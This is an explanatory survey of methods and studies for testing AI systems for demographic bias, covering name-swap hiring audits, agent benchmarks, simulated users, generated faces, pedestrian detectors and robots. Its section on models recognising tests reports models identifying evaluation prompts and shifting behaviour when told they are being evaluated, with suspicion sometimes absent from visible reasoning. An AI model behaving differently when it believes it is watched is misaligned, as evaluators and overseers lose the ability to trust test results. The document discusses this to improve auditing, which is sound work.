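A bare test can miss a disparity because almost everyone passes it. Suppose a model scores every applicant, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The table compares the two groups at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Lower-scoring group passing | Higher-scoring group passing | Gap (points) | Ratio | Applicants needed per group |
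|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 | 99% | 3,600 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 86% | 620 |
| 1.28 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 | 72% | 1,040 |

The scores are the same in all three rows. At the lowest cut-off, the gap is under one percentage point, and a tester would need about 3,600 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. This assumes different people in each group; matched pairs can need fewer. The gap in percentage points is widest at the middle cut-off, but the ratio is worst at the strictest cut-off, the only one that breaks the four-fifths rule.

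All seven models in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks became stricter when the prompt named Meta, but stricter selection explains only part of the change in the gaps between groups. If Mistral's scores followed equally spread bell curves, its gap in the simple setting would correspond to a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations between the group averages. At its 40% acceptance rate in the realistic setting, that difference would produce a gap of about 3.5 points, but the actual gap was 11.6. The gap for Gemma-3 12B changed direction, which a stricter cut-off cannot cause when both groups' scores are equally spread. The company details probably also changed how the models responded to the names.

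A test must therefore use the cut-off that the employer will use. Telling the model to be selective does not ensure this. Under the top-10% rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted 62% of candidates, Gemini 47% and GPT-4o 20%. The tester has to count the acceptances and adjust the set-up until the rate matches the employer's.

If the employer has not chosen a cut-off score, the tester can report results for several. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this for GPT-3.5, which scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, these small differences raised the chance of being hired by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and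 lowered it by 1.4 for Black men.

### Why studies find different directions of bias

An and colleagues later tested five models. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that every model scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. The race result conflicts with Karvonen and Marks's findings, and the gender result conflicts with Wilson and Caliskan's. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports that when Wilson and Caliskan had three models rank over 550 résumés, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time.

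The type of software may explain some of this. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models rather than chatbots. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they resemble the job description. Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suggested post-training as the cause but had no direct evidence for it.

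Gao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of model matters, because they gave 14 models the same candidates and prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

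Other evidence makes it doubtful that model generation alone explains these differences. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that older models, including LLaMA 2 from 2023, favoured women in hiring. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in the study by An and colleagues but favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two studies of résumé screening with the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive race and gender bias while the other found none.

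Results depend on what the model is asked to decide, so a test that counts only interviews would miss a disadvantage in pay. Across the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most of the models offered them less pay. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall. Keita and colleagues also found higher salary estimates for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%, in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, although the gendered wording accounted for part of the difference.

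Asking a model to choose between two people can also magnify a slight preference, because a tiny difference in rating can decide between similar candidates. The 22 models Rozado tested chose the candidate with the female name 56.9% of the time across 70 occupations, even though each résumé appeared once under a male name and once under a female one. When the models rated the résumés one at a time, female names gave a negligible advantage on average.

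The evidence on résumés is mixed. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found significant bias against men in at least one industry in seven of ten models, and for eight of the ten the bias did not vary with the content of the résumé. This suggests differences in résumé content are not the main reason studies disagree. But Karvonen and Marks used only IT workers, and An and colleagues used only entry-level jobs, so differences between occupations could still explain some of the disagreement.

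The wording of a job posting can reverse the gap between women's and men's scores, at least in small models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Women averaged 7.5 and men 7.1 when the postings were full of words such as "collaborative", but women averaged 6.7 and men 6.9 when the postings used words such as "competitive". The job titles differed too, but women's scores also fell when the prompts contained only the job descriptions.

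The same study compared postings that stressed equal opportunity with postings that stressed "cultural fit" and polish. With the second kind, the average score fell from 8.5 to 6.3 for Black candidates and from 7.2 to 6.2 for white candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for non-white candidates, whose scores did fall further, but white candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of posting. The prompts stated each candidate's race, which real applications seldom do, so the effect of a name alone may be smaller.

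The model and the question are the best-supported explanations, because some of these studies changed one of them and held the rest constant. Prompts clearly matter too, but nobody can yet predict which way they will shift the results. Karvonen and Marks found that deleting the diversity phrases made little difference, while Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that similar wording had a large effect in smaller models.

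Newer models may be less biased. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the estimated gap was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, close to the rate at which a gap is easiest to see, so a lenient cut-off cannot explain the result. However, the prompts were minimal, so employers cannot infer how these models would behave with company details like those that Karvonen and Marks added. The study also did not test models acting over several steps as AI agents, or whether recruiters would follow the models' advice.

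Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models one profile under four names and later asked what the request had been for. The models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. This kind of test is useless for ranking models, because every model passes it.

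To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed profiles of four quality levels and made each race appear equally often at each level and in each position on the list. Only 2% of the models' answers then described the request as a bias test. The disguised hiring test still found no penalty for minority candidates, and an enlarged version ruled out a penalty as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Being first on the list affected a candidate's ranking at least as much as any demographic difference did.

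### Do standard benchmarks predict bias in use?

Developers often report a model's score on a standard bias benchmark, a fixed set of short questions. In one such benchmark, the model reads sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and has to identify who "she" is. A model that relies on stereotypes will choose the secretary, though "she" refers to the physician.

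Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations predict how models behave in ordinary use. They gave seven models these tests, then had the same models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to do various jobs, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The model with the least bias on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than would be expected by chance.

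The results on the three writing tasks were also largely uncorrelated, so replacing the benchmark with a single realistic task would not have helped much. Seven models are a small sample, and none of the tasks involved choosing between people, so the study does not show that benchmarks are equally uninformative about hiring. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who offers a benchmark score as evidence that a screening tool is fair. An employer would get much better evidence from a matched-pair test that uses the employer's own prompt, job descriptions and cut-off, and such a test is cheap to run.

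## Testing AI agents in simulated workplaces with simulated users

Name-swapping tests usually ask a model for one answer, such as whether to interview an applicant. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, email or databases, so it makes many smaller decisions before the final one. A recruiting agent might look up one applicant's employer and not another's, write to one applicant's referee once and another's three times, or give up sooner on some applicants' missing certificates. Two applicants could be treated unequally and still get the same answer, or small differences could add up to different answers. An exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

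### How testers build the workplace

In tau-bench, a widely used test described in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent does customer-service work for an invented company. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. A simulated user, which is a second language model, plays the customer from written instructions. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order and the stock in a database, and make the exchange within the shop's rules. A program then checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent's messages included all the required information.

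To test for unequal treatment, a tester would run the same task many times for each customer name or dialect, restoring the database before each run. The final state of the database shows only whether customers got what they asked for, while the logs show how many searches the agent made, how often it asked for proof and whether it offered an alternative before refusing. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) reports separate results for the approach, interview, shortlist and final choice in a simulated hiring process.

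Faulty tasks weaken such a test. According to *J-tau* (2026), tau-bench still contains some tasks that no agent can solve and others that have no single right answer. An agent will fail an unsolvable task whichever group the customer belongs to, so including such tasks narrows the measured gap between groups' success rates and makes a real gap harder to detect.

### Gaps along the way

*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) examined the separate steps of an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model directs the agent and can call six kinds of tool, including one that outlines structures in the image and one that finds the area a phrase refers to. The study tested five models as the director on two sets of questions, and compared men with women and people under 60 with older people.

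The gaps in final accuracy were small. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the gap between age groups was about 2.5 percentage points on 2,000 questions balanced by age. This is weak evidence of a disparity, because chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.8 points in a test of that size. Accuracy differed between groups by as much as 50 points on questions where the agent used the outlining tool. The agent was also more likely to call the phrase-finding tool repeatedly for men and for older patients.

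When an agent seldom uses a tool, there are few questions for such a comparison, so the largest gaps may also be the least certain. The study also compared different patients, whose illnesses may have called for different tools. Giving the agent the same image twice, with only the age in the notes changed, would better test whether age itself altered the agent's steps.

### Do agents' actions differ from their answers?

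Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether models discriminate when they act. The models used invented profiles to decide whether to advance a job applicant, approve a loan or escalate a patient's case. They also gave each applicant a score out of 100, each loan a price tier and each patient an urgency rating. Every profile appeared under six names, which signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B did all three tasks, while the reported results for Claude Sonnet and Claude Fable cover only hiring. The four models made 7,909 decisions in total in June and August 2026.

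The benchmark compares direct answers with responses to three prompts meant to resemble an agent's work. One asks the model to reason step by step, another asks it to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and the third lets it request one more piece of information. The gaps between groups did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate, which suggests that asking for deliberation makes little difference. But as Morla and colleagues acknowledge, every decision was a single call to the model, with no tools, no second agent and no reply to requests for information. The results therefore cannot show whether a working agent would treat people differently.

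The gaps between groups were small. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring, two with direct answers and two with the staged debate. White men's names scored lowest in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group. In Sonnet's direct answers, the selection rate was 50% for white men's names and 64.6% for Black women's, a ratio of 77%, which is below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. With only five names per group, a few unusual names could account for some of these differences. Haiku requested more information about 17% of the Black women and 8% of the white women in hiring, but with 60 decisions per group, that difference could easily arise by chance.

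Morla and colleagues also corrected a mistake in their earlier draft that any test with more than two groups could repeat. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers compare the spread between groups with the spread between runs of the same prompt. The draft compared six groups with only two runs, which exaggerates disparity because six answers are more likely than two to differ by chance. Suppose a model accepts each applicant 10% of the time, at random. Two identical applicants would get different answers 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time, while six would get answers that are not all the same 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶, or 47%, of the time. Comparing six groups with two runs would therefore suggest that the applicants' names had multiplied disagreement by 2.6, even though they had no effect. For scores that follow a bell curve, the factor is 2.25. The draft had reported a ratio of about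 2.4 as substantial disparity, but this error accounted for nearly all of it. Testers can avoid the error by comparing six groups with the spread expected from six runs of the same prompt.

*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) comes closer to comparing answers with actions. It compared résumé screening in a single call with a two-agent procedure, and found that the second procedure changed which applicants passed, not just how many. The exchange between agents may not have caused the change, because the two procedures also used different information, amounts of computing and decision rules. To settle the question, a tester would have to give the same model the same matched pairs twice, once asking for a direct answer and once providing working tools.

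### Several agents deciding together

Some companies are exploring systems in which several agents discuss a case. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 such systems, each with three different models. The models used short profiles to predict whether people earned over $50,000 or would default on a loan, and debated for up to five rounds. The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the systems on the income task. In one format the models discussed the case from the start, and in the other each model wrote its own draft first.

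| Members | Gap for each member alone | Discussion from the start | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Debate usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, by a median of 3% on the income task and 8% on the loan task. In the worst 1% of comparisons with a single member, the gap more than doubled, and on some other measures it grew up to tenfold. Part of the reason is that some members had almost no gap to begin with, so even a tiny change could multiply it. The samples were also small. If a third of the 488 people in the income test were women, as in the full dataset, four changed answers about women could move a gap from 10.9 to 13.3 points. The study is therefore better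 evidence for testing a combined system in its own right than for the claim that debate makes bias worse.

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make agents favour one group. When they did this to every agent, the whole system's bias exceeded the sum of the individual biases.

### Playing a role is a different matter

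In many papers on biased agents, researchers tell an agent to play a member of a demographic group. This shows how the model portrays the group, which may differ from how it would treat a real member.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several racial, gender and political groups. Each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation. Only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character from the other political groups did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

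The atlas contains 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed, but it does not show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them. They paired everyday activities with race, gender or politics in 804 combinations, and if the first scenario showed no significant difference, they generated up to three more. Four tries at the 5% level would produce a false alarm for at most about 19% of the combinations, or roughly 150, so chance cannot explain most of the 506 cases. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, reproduced the order of the groups in over 92% of the 306 cases the researchers reran.

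Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved a review for bias. Participants tended to choose cases with high stakes or a group whose members all acted alike, but they agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance. Some also accepted stereotypes they found believable. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another thought it was realistic. A public panel can help decide which disparities to examine, but it may overlook a stereotype that its members share.

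Assigning an agent a demographic role can also change how well it performs. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, found that DeepSeek-V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when they told it that it was from Africa. In the same game, the racial role that lowered Qwen3's score the most was white, from 61.7 to 37.9. The baseline runs had no role prompt, so some of the loss may come from role-playing in general. These results matter if a company tells an agent to act as a particular kind of person, but they do not show that the agent would serve African customers worse.

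Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, separately measured how agents treat others who have a demographic label and how agents behave when role-playing under one. They had pairs of agents disagree, labelled one agent in each pair with a race or gender, and kept its opening argument the same whatever the label. To measure treatment, they recorded how often the unlabelled agent gave way. With GPT-4o in a persuasion task, agents labelled white persuaded the other agent 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 percentage points less often than agents with any other racial label. To measure role-playing, they recorded how often the labelled agent gave way. On average, the difference between the most and least favoured groups was 6.7 percentage points for treatment and 4.7 for role-playing. Only the treatment result bears on how an agent might treat a colleague or customer.

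### When a language model plays the customer

Simulated users can also distort a test if they imitate people poorly. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people. They chose 18 retail tasks from tau-bench, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, from tasks that a GPT-4o agent had failed in all five trial runs with simulated customers to tasks it had completed in all five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks with the same agent. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups, defined by age and by dialect or country, had about 40 people.

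The mismatch in the table is the gap between the agent's success rate with real people and its success rate with simulated users, averaged over the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Mismatch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
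| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Simulated users were the worst match for AAVE speakers and, among younger participants, also for Indians. The agent's success rate was 11 points lower for AAVE speakers than for speakers of Standard American English, a significant difference after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points. Differences between countries were not significant.

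Simulated users had an average success rate of 50% on the 18 tasks, almost the same as white Americans. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have seen no sign that the agent did worse for AAVE speakers.

The simulated users were also easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They used polite expressions in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failed conversations with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. A developer who relies on simulations may therefore overlook an agent's difficulty in recovering from ordinary misunderstandings, and that difficulty could affect some groups more than others.

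Adding demographic details to a simulated user can create a disparity. When the researchers gave it names and cities from particular countries, the agent succeeded with 55.6% of the "Indian" customers and 47.8% of the "Nigerian" ones. The gap was almost 8 points, compared with 2.5 among real participants, though results varied enough between runs that the larger gap could be noise. The details brought the simulation closer to real Indians but further from real Kenyans. The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the agent's success rate, which rose from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of retail tasks when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role. A tester who used different models to play different groups could mistake the effect of the model for unequal treatment.

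Even a perfect simulation would show some mismatch on this measure. Each task was run only five times, so some tasks looked harder or easier than they were, and averaging distances counts random errors in either direction as mismatch. These problems affect every group, so they probably do not explain the large difference between the two American groups. But race and dialect coincided in the sample, so the study cannot separate their effects. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer agents may serve AAVE speakers better, but developers would have to check this with real people. Simulated users are still useful for finding possible problems cheaply, especially if several models take turns as the customer.

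### When the model can tell it is a test

Simulated workplaces contain clues that they are not real. For instance, the customers in the tasks that Seshadri and colleagues adapted had email addresses at example.com. A model that identifies the setting as a test may behave differently from how it would with real customers.

Betley and colleagues measured the effect of telling models about a test. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was not, and in other runs they reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the donation rule, so an unaffected model's estimates should send the donation to the good cause about half the time. They defined bias as twice the amount by which the share of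 such estimates exceeds one half, so a model with a share of 90% has a bias of 0.8. Bias was roughly 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6.

They then repeated the task on some of the models with a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. It brought Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost to zero and made Gemini 3.1 Pro's negative, so Gemini landed on the bad side more than half the time.

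This bias came from the models' own values, and the experiment did not vary anybody's race, sex or age, so its size can't be used to estimate how much the same note would shrink a demographic disparity. The direction of the change might also differ, since a model trying not to look prejudiced could favour minority applicants more during a test. The risk that a model behaves differently in an obvious test than in use still applies to demographic bias. It is also unclear how the note worked, since it may have prompted the models to take more care whether or not they already suspected a test. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring test is more direct evidence about demographic bias. It found no penalty for minority candidates, but it did not involve agents.

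Testers cannot reliably tell from a model's reasoning whether it suspects a test. In the donation task, Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning showed clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of runs, but the summaries that customers normally see showed it in only 2.6%, and suspicion can influence a model that never mentions it. Testers can instead run the same matched pairs with and without the note and compare the gaps. If the gap changes, the disparity depends on what the model believes about the situation. If it does not change, the model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have taken both versions for a test. Replaying real customer conversations with only the names changed would leave fewer clues that the conversation is a test, but the replay cannot continue once the agent says something the original customer never answered.

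## Rendered faces, streets and robot tasks

A tester can change only the customer's name in a prompt. Photographs of two people are harder to match because they also differ in hair, clothing, pose, light and background, any of which could cause an error. Testers therefore generate images with software, changing a person's apparent skin tone or age while trying to keep everything else the same. They can also create situations that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as a child stepping into the road in fog.

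### A controlled experiment on faces

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They used portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and three systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, asked whether skin tone caused such errors. They worked as follows:

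1. They used StyleGAN2, a public image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a face, to make 5,000 faces. People recruited online rated each face for skin tone, apparent gender, hair length, age and other features.
2. From the ratings they worked out which change in the numbers made skin darker, which made hair longer, and so on. Each such change is a direction in the space of possible lists.
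3. They adjusted the directions so that moving along one of them would leave the other features alone.
4. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set contained every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
5. People rated all 8,000 images, and their ratings, not the generator's settings, served as the correct answers. Dropping images that looked fake or ambiguous left 5,713.
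6. They ran the classifiers on the adult faces and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected errors, with the other features held constant.

The third step separates attributes that change together, such as hair length and feminine appearance. Without this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Suppose direction h increases hair length and direction g increases feminine appearance, both have length 1, and their dot product, h·g, is 0.3. One step along h then also raises the femininity score by 0.3. A step along h − 0.3g leaves that score unchanged, because (h − 0.3g)·g = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

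The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and, at 1.2 cents each, cost about $6,200.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own, which had shown the same pattern of errors on the portraits as the commercial systems. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all mattered, and the classifiers were especially likely to misclassify women with short hair.

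Hair length could explain the earlier result because almost no light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 70% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates will be 14.6% for dark-skinned women and 3.8% for light-skinned women.

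Portraits of dark-skinned women still produced more errors, but the likely cause is now hair length, which resembles a neutral-looking criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage. The remedy changes too, because adding pictures of dark-skinned women to the training data would help mainly if they had short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommended adding more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

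The evidence that skin tone does not matter is weaker than the evidence that hair does. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, an attribute nobody had rated. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which would hide a real disadvantage. The generator also tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, so darkening them tests the effect of skin colour but not of other facial features that vary with ancestry. Lengthening men's hair often added a beard, which may be why long hair did not seem to cause errors for men.

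Testing face recognition also requires several generated pictures that pass for the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) tested three public models using 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human judgements of whether a pair showed one person or two. People tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so such a test needs raters from every group it covers. Otherwise it could count the raters' mistakes as the software's.

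### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

A self-driving car must detect pedestrians to brake for them. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that research-grade detectors were worse at detecting people with darker skin. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 real street photographs. Annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as adults or children, and one set of photographs already had skin-tone labels. The researchers counted a pedestrian as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

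*Bias Behind the Wheel*, the retitled final version of the study, reports that the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults. All eight did worse on children. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults. The average gap between children and adults was 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night, but the night photographs included only about 70 children, so the increase could be due to chance. At night the detectors also missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men.

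The final version of the study found no significant average gap between how often detectors missed dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians. The first version had reported that they missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often, a finding King's College London publicised in *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost all of that gap, with differences of 31 and 28 points, while the other six averaged 0.2. Each of the two missed 38.8% of dark-skinned pedestrians in the first version, but no more than 5.3% at any level of contrast in the final version, which used the same photographs. The most likely explanation is an error in processing the first results.

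Children occupy fewer pixels than adults, and detectors struggle with small figures. Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians detectors missed tended to be small in the picture, but this does not show that size explains the whole gap in detection between children and adults. In a simulated street, a tester could move a child closer to the car until the child appeared as tall as an adult in the image. If the gap disappeared, a higher-resolution camera might solve much of the problem. If it remained, developers would have reason to check whether their training data contained too few children.

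Simulation can also supply weather conditions that are missing from photograph datasets. Li and colleagues had few photographs of rain and almost none of fog or snow. They decided against generating more because simple filters do not reproduce fog's effects on a scene, and because real fog makes people's age and skin tone hard to label. In a simulator, the tester already knows each character's age and skin tone, even in fog.

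*RESFL* (2025) takes this approach with CARLA, a driving simulator. It uses three towns, ranging from suburban streets to a dense centre, and varies the severity of the conditions. Researchers rated each pedestrian character by eye on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). They can then compare the same characters in clear and difficult conditions.

*ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) gives CARLA's pedestrians five behavioural types so that they cross the road in more varied ways. But real people vary continuously in mobility, attention and willingness to take risks, and the simulated pedestrians do not exchange looks with drivers or follow local crossing customs. A test with them could therefore miss a disparity that arises because one group crosses more slowly or hesitates more at the kerb.

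These simulators offer good control over conditions, but they are poor evidence of how large a gap is on real roads, partly because their libraries contain a limited number of characters. If a library has three dark-skinned characters and two wear black coats, a detector that often misses people in black coats will seem to miss people because of their dark skin. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every character the same range of clothes, and they should report the number of distinct characters as well as the number of images. They also need to add people whom standard libraries may leave out, such as wheelchair users who travel backwards by pushing with their feet.

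### Robots that act on faces and descriptions

A robot can act physically on a mistaken or prejudiced judgement. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to test a published system for controlling a robot arm. The system used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, to match commands with objects. Two blocks lay near an empty box, and each block carried a photograph of a face from a database of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. The researchers gave the arm 62 commands to pack a particular block, with descriptions such as "person", "doctor" and "criminal".

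In 1.3 million trials, the arm packed blocks with men's faces about 50% of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40% of the time. The widest gap, almost 12 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women. To separate stereotypes from this overall difference, the researchers expressed each group's rate relative to white men's, then compared the results for each command with those for "person". By this measure, the arm picked Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor", and it picked women of every ethnicity less often for "doctor".

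None of the faces could show whether someone was a doctor or a criminal, so the right response was to pack neither block. The arm packed neither in 33% of trials, but it had no way to refuse a command, so it may have failed to find a match in those trials.

The enormous number of trials makes the results look more certain than they are, because the trials reused the same 597 photographs. Hundt and colleagues also counted any statistically significant difference as a "malignant stereotype", and with so many trials even a gap of about half a point qualified. The 10-point gap between men and women is much harder to dismiss. Hundt and colleagues argued that a system that fails in simulation is not ready for physical tests, which is a sensible rule for robots because a failure in a physical test can injure somebody.

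*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that choose a robot's actions. The researchers described a situation in words and calculated the probability that the model assigned to each permitted action. The robot would take the most probable action. In one task, the model chose whether the robot should stand close to a German person, at a moderate distance or far away. Other tasks asked how far to trust someone at work, whom to rescue first and who posed a security risk. When the model had to choose between two people, the researchers averaged the results over both orders of listing them.

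The models classified people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". The test used only text, so it is evidence about decisions made once a robot has a label for a person. It could not show whether a robot's camera would assign that label correctly, or detect the person at all.

Newer simulations combine vision with decisions. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a model that processes images and text controls a household robot. It receives rendered views of the home, the residents' speech and records of earlier interactions, then decides whether and how to act. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes, including 150 each with an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. These households differ in relationships and routines as well as age, so a test for unequal treatment by age would have to replay the same episodes and change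 only the residents' apparent age.

*RobotEQ* (2026) reports that pictures taken from a robot's viewpoint are scarce, especially of people of different ages, and uses generated images to fill part of the gap. With generated images, unintended changes are again a problem. If a generator makes most older people look frail, the test will measure how the robot responds to frailty as well as age.

### Light, and checks against real images

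Rendering software can also misrepresent skin. Dark skin returns less of the light that enters it, so surface reflections make up more of what a camera records. Software that handles those reflections badly will distort dark faces more than light ones. *True to Tone?* (2026) studies how a modern rendering engine reproduces skin tone when it turns photographs into virtual people, and cites earlier criticism of the assumptions about dark skin in such software. Real cameras also lose detail in dim light, so a night scene rendered without that loss could hide a disparity between groups.

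To validate a simulation, testers can film real people in a few conditions, rebuild the scenes with the same poses, distances and light, and run the same detector on both. They need to compare the gap between groups in the simulation with the gap in the footage, separately for each condition, because overall accuracy can match even when the gaps differ. For example, a detector might miss 10% of light-skinned and 30% of dark-skinned people in the footage, but 20% of each group in the simulation. If the two groups are the same size, the overall miss rate is 20% in both cases, even though the 20-point gap in the footage is missing from the simulation.

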